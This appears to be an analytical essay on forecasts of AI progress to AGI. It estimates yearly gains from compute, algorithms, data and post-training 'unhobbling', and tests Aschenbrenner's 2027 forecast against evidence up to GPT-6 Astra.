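In 2024, two researchers named Eli and Joel, working for the AI risk assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to extend the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate a trend over time. A stolen or openly released model can become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it, so the safety margin a model needs depends partly on how fast these gains arrive. Eli and Joel called their results "very rough estimates" and concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments.

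The survey is a poor basis for a trend because it mostly measured each technique once, on different benchmarks, and couldn't show whether a new technique adds to the older ones or replaces them. Eli and Joel prioritized finding out how well the techniques combine and testing dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on an abstract "average task".

The only specific yearly figure comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company's rules for deciding when its models need stronger safeguards. A note in version 2.0, from October 2024, estimates how fast the effective compute of leading models grew from 2018 to early 2024:

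$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35 \text{ times per year}$$

The 4.2 is for growth in training compute, the 2.8 is for algorithmic efficiency, and the 3 is for post-training enhancements. The note links to Epoch AI's research for the first two. It calls the third an "informal estimate" and gives no source or reasoning for it.

Anthropic used this number to set a threshold at which AI would be dramatically speeding up AI research, defined as two years of normal progress in one. At 35x a year, two years of progress is 35 squared, which the policy rounds to 1,000x. Without the factor for post-training, the threshold would have been about 140x.

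A rate of 3x a year is about 0.5 OOM, the rate some readers attribute to Aschenbrenner for unhobbling. Anthropic's note is the closest thing to published support for it, but the support is weak. Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic schedules new tests after six months of post-training improvements, and explains that it uses calendar time because it doesn't yet have a metric for their effect. The rate also looks high for the period it covers. Six years at 3x a year would be about 700x, whereas chat tuning was worth about 1x on GPT-4's exams, and METR's rough comparison suggests about 10x for post-training on agent tasks.

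Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the estimate in May 2025. The July 2026 version has a simpler example, in which 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms give a 9x "effective scaleup". The example has no separate factor for post-training, but it is only an illustration, so the omission may not mean that Anthropic changed its mind.

### Estimates of all software progress

There is more evidence on software progress as a whole, meaning all improvement that doesn't come from more training compute. In February 2026, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, collected the main results for Epoch AI and added his own best guess. His list includes another study he co-wrote (2025), one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025), and Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025).

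| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%) |
| Ho and others, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x–50x (95%) |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20x | 2x–200x (80%) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

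The interval for the 2024 estimate is much wider than the original paper's 1.8x to 5x because it comes from a later calculation with updated data. In their 2025 study, Ho and others also got 10x or 20x a year using other methods on the same question.

Ho doesn't put much weight on his exact number, and jokes that it might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". He is more confident that the gain is several times a year, because different methods agree on that much. He also cites a direct comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. (GPT-3 was a base model and gpt-oss-20b is a finished reasoning model, so some of that gain is unhobbling.)

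### How researchers fit these rates

Every method needs each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks tend to become too easy before anyone can use them to measure a long trend.

The simplest method is to pick a level of capability, plot the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them to measure how fast the required compute falls. If the lowest compute used to reach some score drops from $10^{25}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP in a year, the rate at that level is 10x a year. Scher did this at several levels for models from 2023 to 2025, using an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his judgment of which levels were most informative was about 60x.

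Each line passes through only a few models, so some of the results are absurd. One of Scher's lines implies a gain of 30,000x a year. Ho mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that repeated every month, the yearly gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold.

Scher is also measuring catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute. Distillation speeds up catch-up but doesn't advance the frontier. Aschenbrenner's forecast is about the leading lab, and a catch-up rate of 20x doesn't mean that lab gains 20x in effective compute each year.

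The other main method is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and date, as Ho and colleagues did with their "effective" parameters and data. This uses all the models at once, so a single odd pair matters less. But the equation assumes that every lab has equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill objected that this could make the estimated growth rate much too high or too low. According to Epoch AI, the true rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate in one of Ho's papers.

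An invented example shows why. Lab A trains a model with $10^{24}$ FLOP that scores 50, and in the same year Lab B trains one with $10^{25}$ FLOP that scores 70. If their software is equally good, an OOM of compute is worth 20 points. The next year, both labs gain 10 points without using more compute, so their software has improved by half an OOM, or about 3x. But suppose Lab B had better software in the first year, worth 10 of its 20-point lead. An OOM of compute is then worth only 10 points, and the same 10-point gain is a 10x improvement in software. If Lab B instead had worse software, an OOM of compute is worth more than 20 points, and the improvement is less than 3x.

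Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for such differences. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and modelled the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, using separate terms for compute, release period and developer. Ten times more compute multiplied the odds by about 2.2. For the same compute and developer, models from the last period had about twice the odds of those from the first, equivalent to a 7.5x gain in effective compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year.

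Whitfill was right that labs differ a lot. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. The estimated gain is still several times a year after correcting for these differences. But their method treats each developer's advantage as constant, even though models from the same developer also varied widely, with those at the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The rate also depends on the benchmark. On hard maths problems, the gain over the same period was 11x instead of 7.5x.

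### Why there is no separate figure for post-training

Dividing Ho's 10x for all training by the 3x for pretraining gives a post-training rate of about 3x, which matches Anthropic's informal estimate, though probably by coincidence. The 10x and 3x estimates cover different years, and dividing opposite ends of their intervals gives anything from a large loss to a gain of about 30x.

A direct estimate would need to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Suppose a developer keeps the same base model for a year, and its finished model's score on a test rises from 40% to 60%. If the developer used the same amount of post-training compute both times, its methods improved, but if it used 100 times as much the second time, they may not have improved at all. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to tell which happened.

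The estimates in the table therefore only partly capture post-training. Mertens and colleagues, for example, calculate compute from a model's parameters and training tokens, a rule made for pretraining. If a long run of reinforcement learning raises a model's score, their data include the higher score but may omit the compute used for that run. In that case, the gain looks like better software even though it came from more compute.

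### Where does the measured progress come from?

At 10x a year, efficiency would have grown about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this suspicious because the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks some of the measured gain came from a few innovations that became more valuable with scale, and most of the rest came from better data.

Byrnes goes further and argues that people have mistaken a few one-time changes for a steady exponential. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, have totaled less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He multiplies about 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, at most 1.5x for five smaller changes, and 2x for everything else. The estimate for the smaller changes comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that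 most of the innovations it tested gave small gains.

The 2x for "everything else" is a guess, and Byrnes has no experience training language models. One commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques that the experiments didn't cover, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimiser, gives about 2x on its own. The total could easily be higher than 10x, but it would have to be several thousand x to average even 3x a year over the same period.

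Byrnes also questions a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. Over seven years that would be 16,000x, though Amodei may have meant only the recent rate. Byrnes suspects that some of the 4x is double counting. If a lab buys more chips and its chips drop from 60% of peak speed to 40%, engineers who restore them to 60% have made a 1.5x improvement. That gain is counted as algorithmic progress, but the lab has already counted the new chips at full value under compute.

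As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a fall of about 600x. He suggests that this fall could combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software optimisation and 8x from better data. These are plausible guesses that multiply to the right total, but they show that a large fall in cost doesn't require much progress in algorithms.

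Byrnes puts RLHF, reasoning and tools in a separate category because he doubts that they can really be expressed as efficiency. A commenter replied that they can, since a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. The compute-equivalent gain relies on the same reasoning, which works for a particular benchmark. But the gain ranges from 1x to 100x depending on the test, so it can't be stated as a single yearly rate, and Byrnes's caution seems justified here.

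### Better data or better algorithms?

Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the strongest case that most of the progress comes from better data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese open model from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares the two models to a child who has never seen an exam and one whose parents have prepared them for it since birth. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he can tell, from big AI labs.

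Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data. A 2026 post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. Switching from 2019 to 2025 data was worth 12x, while switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe was worth 3.7x.

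Changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12x and 3.7x would give 44x, about three times as much, so even these two gains can't simply be added in OOMs. The yearly rate is also well below the estimates in the table, probably in part because the models were tiny and the tests were fairly easy. The researchers warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

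Hans Gundlach, who led the work on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is less convinced that data explain most of the progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, he studied a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. He estimates that efficiency improved by about 1.6x a year with the data held fixed, as the contest requires. Better data and better use of data raise this to about 2.2x. But he thinks OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with more text of the same quality, because it repeated a small dataset many times. He puts the gain from data quality alone at 2x to 4x over the period, though he finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests such as advanced maths.

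If data explain much of the progress, the future rate depends on the kind of data. Gains from filtering the web are limited, because most public datasets are selections from the same collection of pages. Labs can keep buying examples from experts and building practice environments for reinforcement learning, but they have to pay for each new skill. Millidge takes the need for these examples and environments as a sign that models still cannot learn as a true AGI would, and it made him expect slightly slower progress towards AGI.

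Data also blur the line between algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling. A practice environment is a kind of data, but labs use it in post-training, and it is useless without a working reinforcement learning method. One can't divide the resulting gain between the data and the method, because neither would have produced it alone.

### Keeping the base model fixed

The cleanest way to measure the yearly rate of post-training gains would be to apply each year's best methods to the same base model with the same compute. Two experiments from the second half of 2026 partly follow this design.

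*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tests how well AI agents can post-train a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on maths and coding with a fixed hardware budget. It scores each attempt by how much it closes the gap between the base model and the official chat-tuned version. The experiment compares ways of guiding the agents, so it doesn't measure a yearly rate of gains. Repeating the test with each year's methods could track progress over time using the same score.

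*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen post-training runs that started from two small models, on up to 1,532 competition maths problems. Among rarely solved problems, largely the same ones became easier in runs from the same starting model, but the correlation in which ones became easier was only 0.25 between the two starting models. What post-training can fix therefore seems to depend heavily on the starting model. If each base model has its own set of improvements that post-training can reach, better base models would keep making new ones available, and the rate of unhobbling would depend partly on the pace of pretraining.

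OpenAI came close to running such an experiment with frontier models when it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model. But it used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, so the improvement between them reflects the added compute as well as any progress in method.

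## How much of the 2027 forecast depends on unhobbling?

Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for unhobbling, and the gains could come late or not at all. That would not change the headline number in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, because its 5 orders of magnitude (100,000x) of effective compute leave unhobbling out. But the essay also forecasts a "drop-in remote worker" that could do an AI researcher's job, and says weak unhobbling might leave "merely expert chatbots". That forecast could fail even if labs deliver the full 100,000x on schedule.

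### If more compute could replace unhobbling

Aschenbrenner doesn't calculate how much a failure of unhobbling would cost. The figures below are an illustration, and they assume that unhobbling is worth a fixed number of OOMs and that extra base effective compute could take its place. One value for unhobbling is 2 OOMs over the four years to the end of 2027, from the rate of 0.5 a year that some readers attribute to him. The other is 3 OOMs, his own conversion for long reasoning. If base effective compute grows by $B$ OOMs in four years and unhobbling adds $U$, then

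$$\text{share of progress} = \frac{U}{B+U} \qquad\qquad \text{delay without it} = \frac{U}{B/4} \text{ years}$$

| Base growth, $B$ | Unhobbling, $U$ | Share of progress | Delay without it | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs (best guess) | 2 OOMs | 29% | 1.6 years | 2029 |
| 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 38% | 2.4 years | 2030 |
| 3 OOMs (low estimate) | 2 OOMs | 40% | 2.7 years | 2030 |
| 3 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 50% | 4 years | End of 2031 |

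On these assumptions, a complete failure of unhobbling would ruin a forecast for 2027 but would delay AGI by only a few years.

The dates in the lower two rows are a little generous, because those rows also use a lower target. They show when base growth alone would reach 5 or 6 OOMs, whereas the target in the upper rows is 7 or 8. Suppose AGI requires 7 OOMs and base effective compute grows by only 3 in four years. Without unhobbling, labs would be 4 OOMs short at the end of 2027, and at 0.75 OOM a year they would need another 5.3 years. Half of that delay would come from slow base growth and half from the missing unhobbling.

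The delay could also be longer if growth slows, as Aschenbrenner expects. He argues that this decade's pace comes from gains that labs can make only once. By 2030, he expects the largest clusters to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, about as much as companies or the economy can afford. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as GDP, or 2% a year. He also expects that by then designers will already have specialised their chips for AI, and most of the suitable researchers will already work in the field. Patel (2025), a podcaster who is more sceptical about 2027, agrees that training compute can't keep growing fourfold a year beyond this decade, whether the limit is chips, power or money.

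If base growth falls to a third of its earlier rate at the end of 2030, the three shorter delays in the table stay the same because they end before the slowdown, but the 4-year delay becomes 6 years. In the example with a fixed requirement of 7 OOMs, the figure rises from 5.3 years to 10. Unhobbling therefore matters most if compute growth also slows, since labs would then have to make up for missing unhobbling gains when extra compute is hardest to get.

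### What does "another jump" include?

The essay argues from OOMs to AGI by analogy. It describes the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as one from preschooler to smart high-schooler, and expects a similar increase in effective compute to produce another such jump. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a long interview released with the essays, Aschenbrenner made the stronger claim to Dwarkesh Patel that "scaling alone" would produce the second jump by 2027 or 2028. But he also said that chat tuning was "a huge win" on the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If tuning produced part of the first jump, scaling would have to contribute more to the second, or new unhobbling would have to make up the difference.

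The size of the gap depends on how we measure the jump. If we measure it by exam results, chat tuning contributed almost nothing, since GPT-4's base model did about as well as the tuned version. Repeating the first jump would then take the same 4.5 to 6 OOMs of base effective compute. The best guess of 5 OOMs would fall short by at most 1 OOM, or about ten months at the best-guess rate.

If it means carrying out tasks, the gap is wider. METR's rough comparison implied that post-training was worth about 10x on its agent tasks. Counting that as 1 OOM makes the first jump worth 5.5 to 7 OOMs, so 5 OOMs with no new unhobbling would fall 0.5 to 2 OOMs short. That is a delay of five months to a year and a half, again assuming that more compute can substitute for better post-training.

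It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was at the level of a high-schooler, as the analogy claims. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objects that competent high-schoolers could do many jobs that GPT-4 couldn't, such as customer service for a car dealership. GPT-4 could write a shopping list in iambic pentameter, which a high-schooler can't, but it could also invent court cases for a legal brief, which a high-schooler probably wouldn't. Kannegieter concludes that a single scale for human and machine intelligence hides the differences that matter.

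Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is "highly imperfect", but answers that GPT-4 had most of the raw intelligence and that obvious limitations kept it from being used. This is a fair description of a model that can pass exams but can't do a job. However, it makes the forecast more dependent on unhobbling. If GPT-4 was a hobbled high-schooler, another jump from scaling alone would produce a hobbled expert, who still couldn't do an AI researcher's work.

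### When compute is no substitute

Aschenbrenner told Patel that there are "two paths to agents". On one of them, more scale can replace unhobbling, because a better base model makes fewer mistakes at each step and can therefore complete longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

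The other path is to teach the model to stop and think. Aschenbrenner compares such a model to a driver who is on autopilot most of the time but asks the passenger to be quiet at a confusing construction site. Scaling improves the autopilot. If labs can also teach deliberate thinking, he expects agents to arrive much sooner.

But greater reliability can't replace everything on the essay's list. A model that never makes a mistake still can't send an invoice without access to email, or remember what a colleague told it last month if nothing recorded the conversation. For tasks like these, base effective compute and unhobbling are separate requirements, and the date of AGI is the later of two dates:

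$$t_{\text{AGI}} = \max\left(t_{\text{base}},\ t_{\text{unhobbling}}\right)$$

This changes the sensitivity calculation. If the base model is ready at the end of 2027 but the necessary unhobbling takes until 2032, AGI arrives in 2032, however many OOMs labs add in between. Calling unhobbling 29% or 38% of the progress also makes no sense, because the other 71% or 62% doesn't produce a remote worker without it.

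On this reading, Aschenbrenner's own dates leave little room for delay. When Patel asked how long it would take to get models to teach themselves and think at length, he guessed "between six months and three years". Counting from June 2024, the upper end of that range is mid-2027, half a year before his deadline. His best guess was also that "true AGI" would need a cluster drawing about 10 gigawatts, which he expected in 2028 or possibly sooner. Either requirement could easily be met after 2027 even if nothing went badly wrong.

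Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, doubts that compute can substitute for new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that scaling models another 100x would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. At the essay's best-guess rate, base effective compute grows 100x in 1.6 years, and the first row of the table uses this same amount of growth to replace unhobbling. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. He runs a start-up that depends on research succeeding, so he isn't a neutral judge, but investors in AI infrastructure aren't neutral either.

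### Does the argument need a common unit?

Aschenbrenner could make his case without converting unhobbling into compute if he treated scaling and unhobbling as separate requirements. He could say that scaling will make models as capable as experts by 2027, and that by then developers will also have given them memory, computer access and the ability to work for weeks. Exams would test the first claim and long projects the second. The essay's final tally is close to this.

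Aschenbrenner does need a common unit to say that long reasoning is worth a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or that enough of it could bring AGI forward. He also uses the unit in the essay's addendum to explain why he expects AGI this decade. He argues that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs instead of years. Nobody knows how many OOMs AGI will take, but he expects labs to get through more than 10 this decade and far fewer in the decades after, so he places much of the probability before the early 2030s.

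This is a good argument for the part of the problem that OOMs measure, but it is weaker if AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had yet. If researchers still have to work out how a model can learn from experience, they might succeed in 2027 or in 2040. The size of the largest cluster is only a rough guide to when, though it helps somewhat because researchers test ideas on chips and the money that pays for clusters also pays for researchers. The less unhobbling behaves like compute, the less reason there is to concentrate the probability of AGI in this decade.

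Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* instead measures progress by results, using the standard deviation of human ability, the unit behind IQ and SAT scores. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5 and did about one standard deviation better on exams. The post estimates a gain of roughly one standard deviation per OOM, with "big error bars". It finds gains of about the same size on competitive programming and maths from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3.

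This puts scaling and reasoning training on one scale without estimating what a larger training run would have achieved. At that rate, 5 OOMs would be worth five standard deviations, the difference between an average person and roughly the best in 3.5 million. But the scale covers only abilities that people are tested on. It could describe an extraordinarily expert chatbot, but not the effect of giving it access to a computer, because there is no distribution of human scores for that.

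### The case that the next steps are obvious

In the optimistic view, pretraining was the hard part and unhobbling is mostly engineering. Aschenbrenner told Patel that thinking for longer might require a model to learn only "a few extra tokens", for habits such as planning and criticising a draft. He contrasts language models with robots, which have no internet-sized record of movement to learn from and have to start with trial and error. Pretraining lets a language model succeed some of the time, so it has successes to learn from. He compares the model to a student who has had years of lectures and is just becoming able to study alone.

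Aschenbrenner was largely right about long reasoning. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) credits him with predicting a category of model that did not yet exist, since OpenAI released o1 only a few months after the essay. Dubach accepts that people close to the San Francisco labs had better information than outsiders, but still sees "real foresight" in the prediction. The prediction's success is good evidence that one item on the list was close in mid-2024, but weaker evidence about the other items, which may be harder.

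Even if the rest requires a breakthrough, the wait may be short. Scott Alexander's May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far away. His list of landmark discoveries that led to today's models includes RLHF in 2022 and chain-of-thought with test-time compute in 2024, both of which Aschenbrenner would call unhobbling. One two-year gap doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a forecast can depend on a new idea and still be reasonable.

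### The case that they are research problems

On the pessimistic view, the word "unhobbling" covers both unsolved research problems and easy fixes such as giving a model a calculator. Patel's main example of an unsolved problem is continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job while doing it. He spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and still hires people for such work. He writes that his editors became extremely good by noticing many small things for themselves.

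Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, fails, and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Better notes help a little, but nobody learns the instrument this way. A model can pick up an editor's taste within one session, but it loses most of that understanding when the session ends, and a written summary often omits the reason for a decision.

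He is also doubtful about computer use, which Aschenbrenner thought "perhaps the most straightforward" ingredient. If a task takes two hours, the model has to work for two hours before its attempt can be scored. Screens also take more compute to process than text, and there is no archive of people using computers as large as the text of the web. Patel points out that even training models on maths and code with checkable answers, which sounds simple in retrospect, took OpenAI until well after GPT-4. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032.

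Aschenbrenner noticed the same gap. In a footnote to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he writes that people turn what they read into lasting skills through practice, and that models have no equivalent way to move what they learn in context "back to the weights". But he discusses this as part of the shortage of training data, and suggests elsewhere that very long context might be enough to introduce a model to a new workplace. His forecast for 2027 relies on this engineering fix rather than on a solution to the research problem.

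Changing the weights is difficult because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, researchers have worked on continual learning for decades, but only with models far smaller than commercial ones, and larger language models may forget more. In December, Patel (2025) argued that short timelines conflict with labs' decision to pay for practice environments that teach models to use a browser or Excel. He reasoned that this spending is wasted if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He writes on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expects early versions of continual learning soon but thinks the human level may take another five to ten years.

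Kannegieter makes a related objection to tools. Access to the internet doesn't teach a model when to search or which result to believe, and he thinks that judgement requires the general intelligence that unhobbling is supposed to deliver. He also points out how often the essay's case for unhobbling relies on words like "could" and "possible". But his wider claim that language models can't reason has held up poorly. Less than a year later, even Patel wrote "It's actually reasoning!" about o3's chains of thought.

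### How much learning does an AI researcher need?

In a reply published below Patel's June essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, says he thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but he considers these differences "more like quantitative than qualitative" and says both are shrinking. If he is right, labs can improve how models learn without a separate breakthrough.

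Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about the taxes but gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, not 2032. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up the remaining research. In his scenario, labs begin with a clumsy solution, retraining the model on its recent work every week and later every day. This path is coherent, but it relies on automated AI research to produce the missing ability, so a forecaster who accepts it can't also assume that automating AI research requires that ability.

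Others doubt that models need to learn in this way. When Patel questioned him about it in February 2026, Dario Amodei was sceptical that continual learning is necessary, since a model might keep its experience in context. At 30,000 tokens of notes a day, a million-token context holds about a month of work, and a 15-million-token context holds 500 days. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, likewise thinks that memory and incremental tricks may be enough for learning a user's preferences. That seems plausible for facts and preferences, which a model can write down, but less convincing for skills learned through practice, such as playing the saxophone.

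The answer also depends on which of the essay's forecasts one means. Aschenbrenner writes that AI systems will be able to automate "basically all cognitive jobs" that people can do remotely. That would include the job of Patel's video editor, whose value lies in months of accumulated taste, so this forecast depends heavily on continual learning. But he also says automating AI research would be "enough", because the automated researchers could solve the remaining problems. Much of their work is text and code, and experiments often show whether an idea worked. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people do. If he is right, the narrower forecast could come true while Patel still needed a human editor.

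## What has driven progress since GPT-4?

*From GPT-4 to AGI* forecast 2 to 3 OOMs of growth in physical compute between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, 1 to 3 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency, and enough unhobbling to turn a chatbot into an agent. With a year left, the low end of the compute forecast is within reach. But in the first two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 0.5 OOM more training compute than it did, so most of their improvement probably came from better algorithms, better data or post-training.

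### The largest runs and the best models

As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$, Grok 4 took 25 times as much, or 1.4 OOMs more. (Epoch AI's full range for GPT-4 gives 1.1 to 1.8 OOMs.)

Grok 4 was ahead of the forecast when it came out in July 2025. Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year from GPT-4's release would have given 1.2 OOMs by then. A year later, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, while the forecast had risen to 1.7 OOMs. Reaching 2 OOMs by the end of 2027 would take a run four times the size of Grok 4's, and reaching 3 OOMs would take one 40 times as large. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from July 2026 through the end of 2027 would bring the total to about 2.4 OOMs.

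Spending on compute has grown much faster than the cost of the largest training run. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the most expensive run costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 90 times higher. This spending presumably includes experiments and serving customers. Aschenbrenner was right that labs would get the money, but they haven't put most of it into single training runs.

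The largest runs also didn't produce the best models. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but didn't clearly beat its rivals. The forecast is roughly on schedule if judged by the largest run, but training compute for the models people actually used grew by less than 0.2 OOM a year.

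When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. This method overestimates the compute of a small model with excellent post-training. Such estimates can't be used to explain progress, because it would be circular to explain a model's scores by a compute figure derived from them.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

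OpenAI had usually increased training compute about 100-fold from one whole-numbered GPT to the next. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. (This compares only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, was expected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.)

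Until about September 2024, labs typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so tripling post-training compute added only about 2% to the total. Reasoning training made that tripling at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, so improving a model through post-training took far less additional compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. This tenfold saving matches the centre of Epoch AI's own estimate for reasoning models, so it is not independent evidence for the value of reasoning training.

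OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. But a bigger model is slower and more expensive to run in reinforcement learning environments, and OpenAI would have needed more post-training data and experiments. It was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

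GPT-5 is good evidence that post-training offered the cheapest gains in 2025, but not that it produced most of the progress since GPT-4. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o's base model, a better base can't explain why GPT-5 beats GPT-4o. But GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4, and pretraining may account for much of the improvement between those two.

For one generation, OpenAI seems to have reduced physical compute and more than made up for it with post-training. This also counts against treating base effective compute as the main driver of progress and unhobbling as an extra.

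### What happened with GPT-6?

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the training budget, and labs could then no longer use it to improve models without much more compute. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though a shortage of good training text or practice environments might prevent that increase.

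OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because a lab can invest heavily in pretraining research without training a bigger model. Outsiders can't check directly because OpenAI has generally kept training compute secret since GPT-4.

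Test scores don't show what drove progress either. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. No one can convert scores that close to the maximum into a multiple of compute. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. A bigger base model, more reinforcement learning or both could have produced the four-point gain.

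Astra improved at computer use, one of the three abilities that Aschenbrenner said a remote worker would need. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The essay treated computer use as unhobbling, but the gain may not come from unhobbling alone, since the two models may differ in pretraining, the software around them, or other ways.

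### How well do the audits support the forecast?

A one-year audit, published online in June 2025, tried to measure all three drivers from public data. It gave unhobbling a rate of 0.5 OOM a year, though Aschenbrenner never gave it one. For physical compute, the audit compared later models with a line rising 0.5 OOM a year from GPT-4's release. Grok 3 was about 0.4 OOM above the line, Claude Opus 4 was about 0.2 below it (on a speculative estimate), and Llama 4 Behemoth was about 0.8 below. The method is sound, although the models vary widely around the line.

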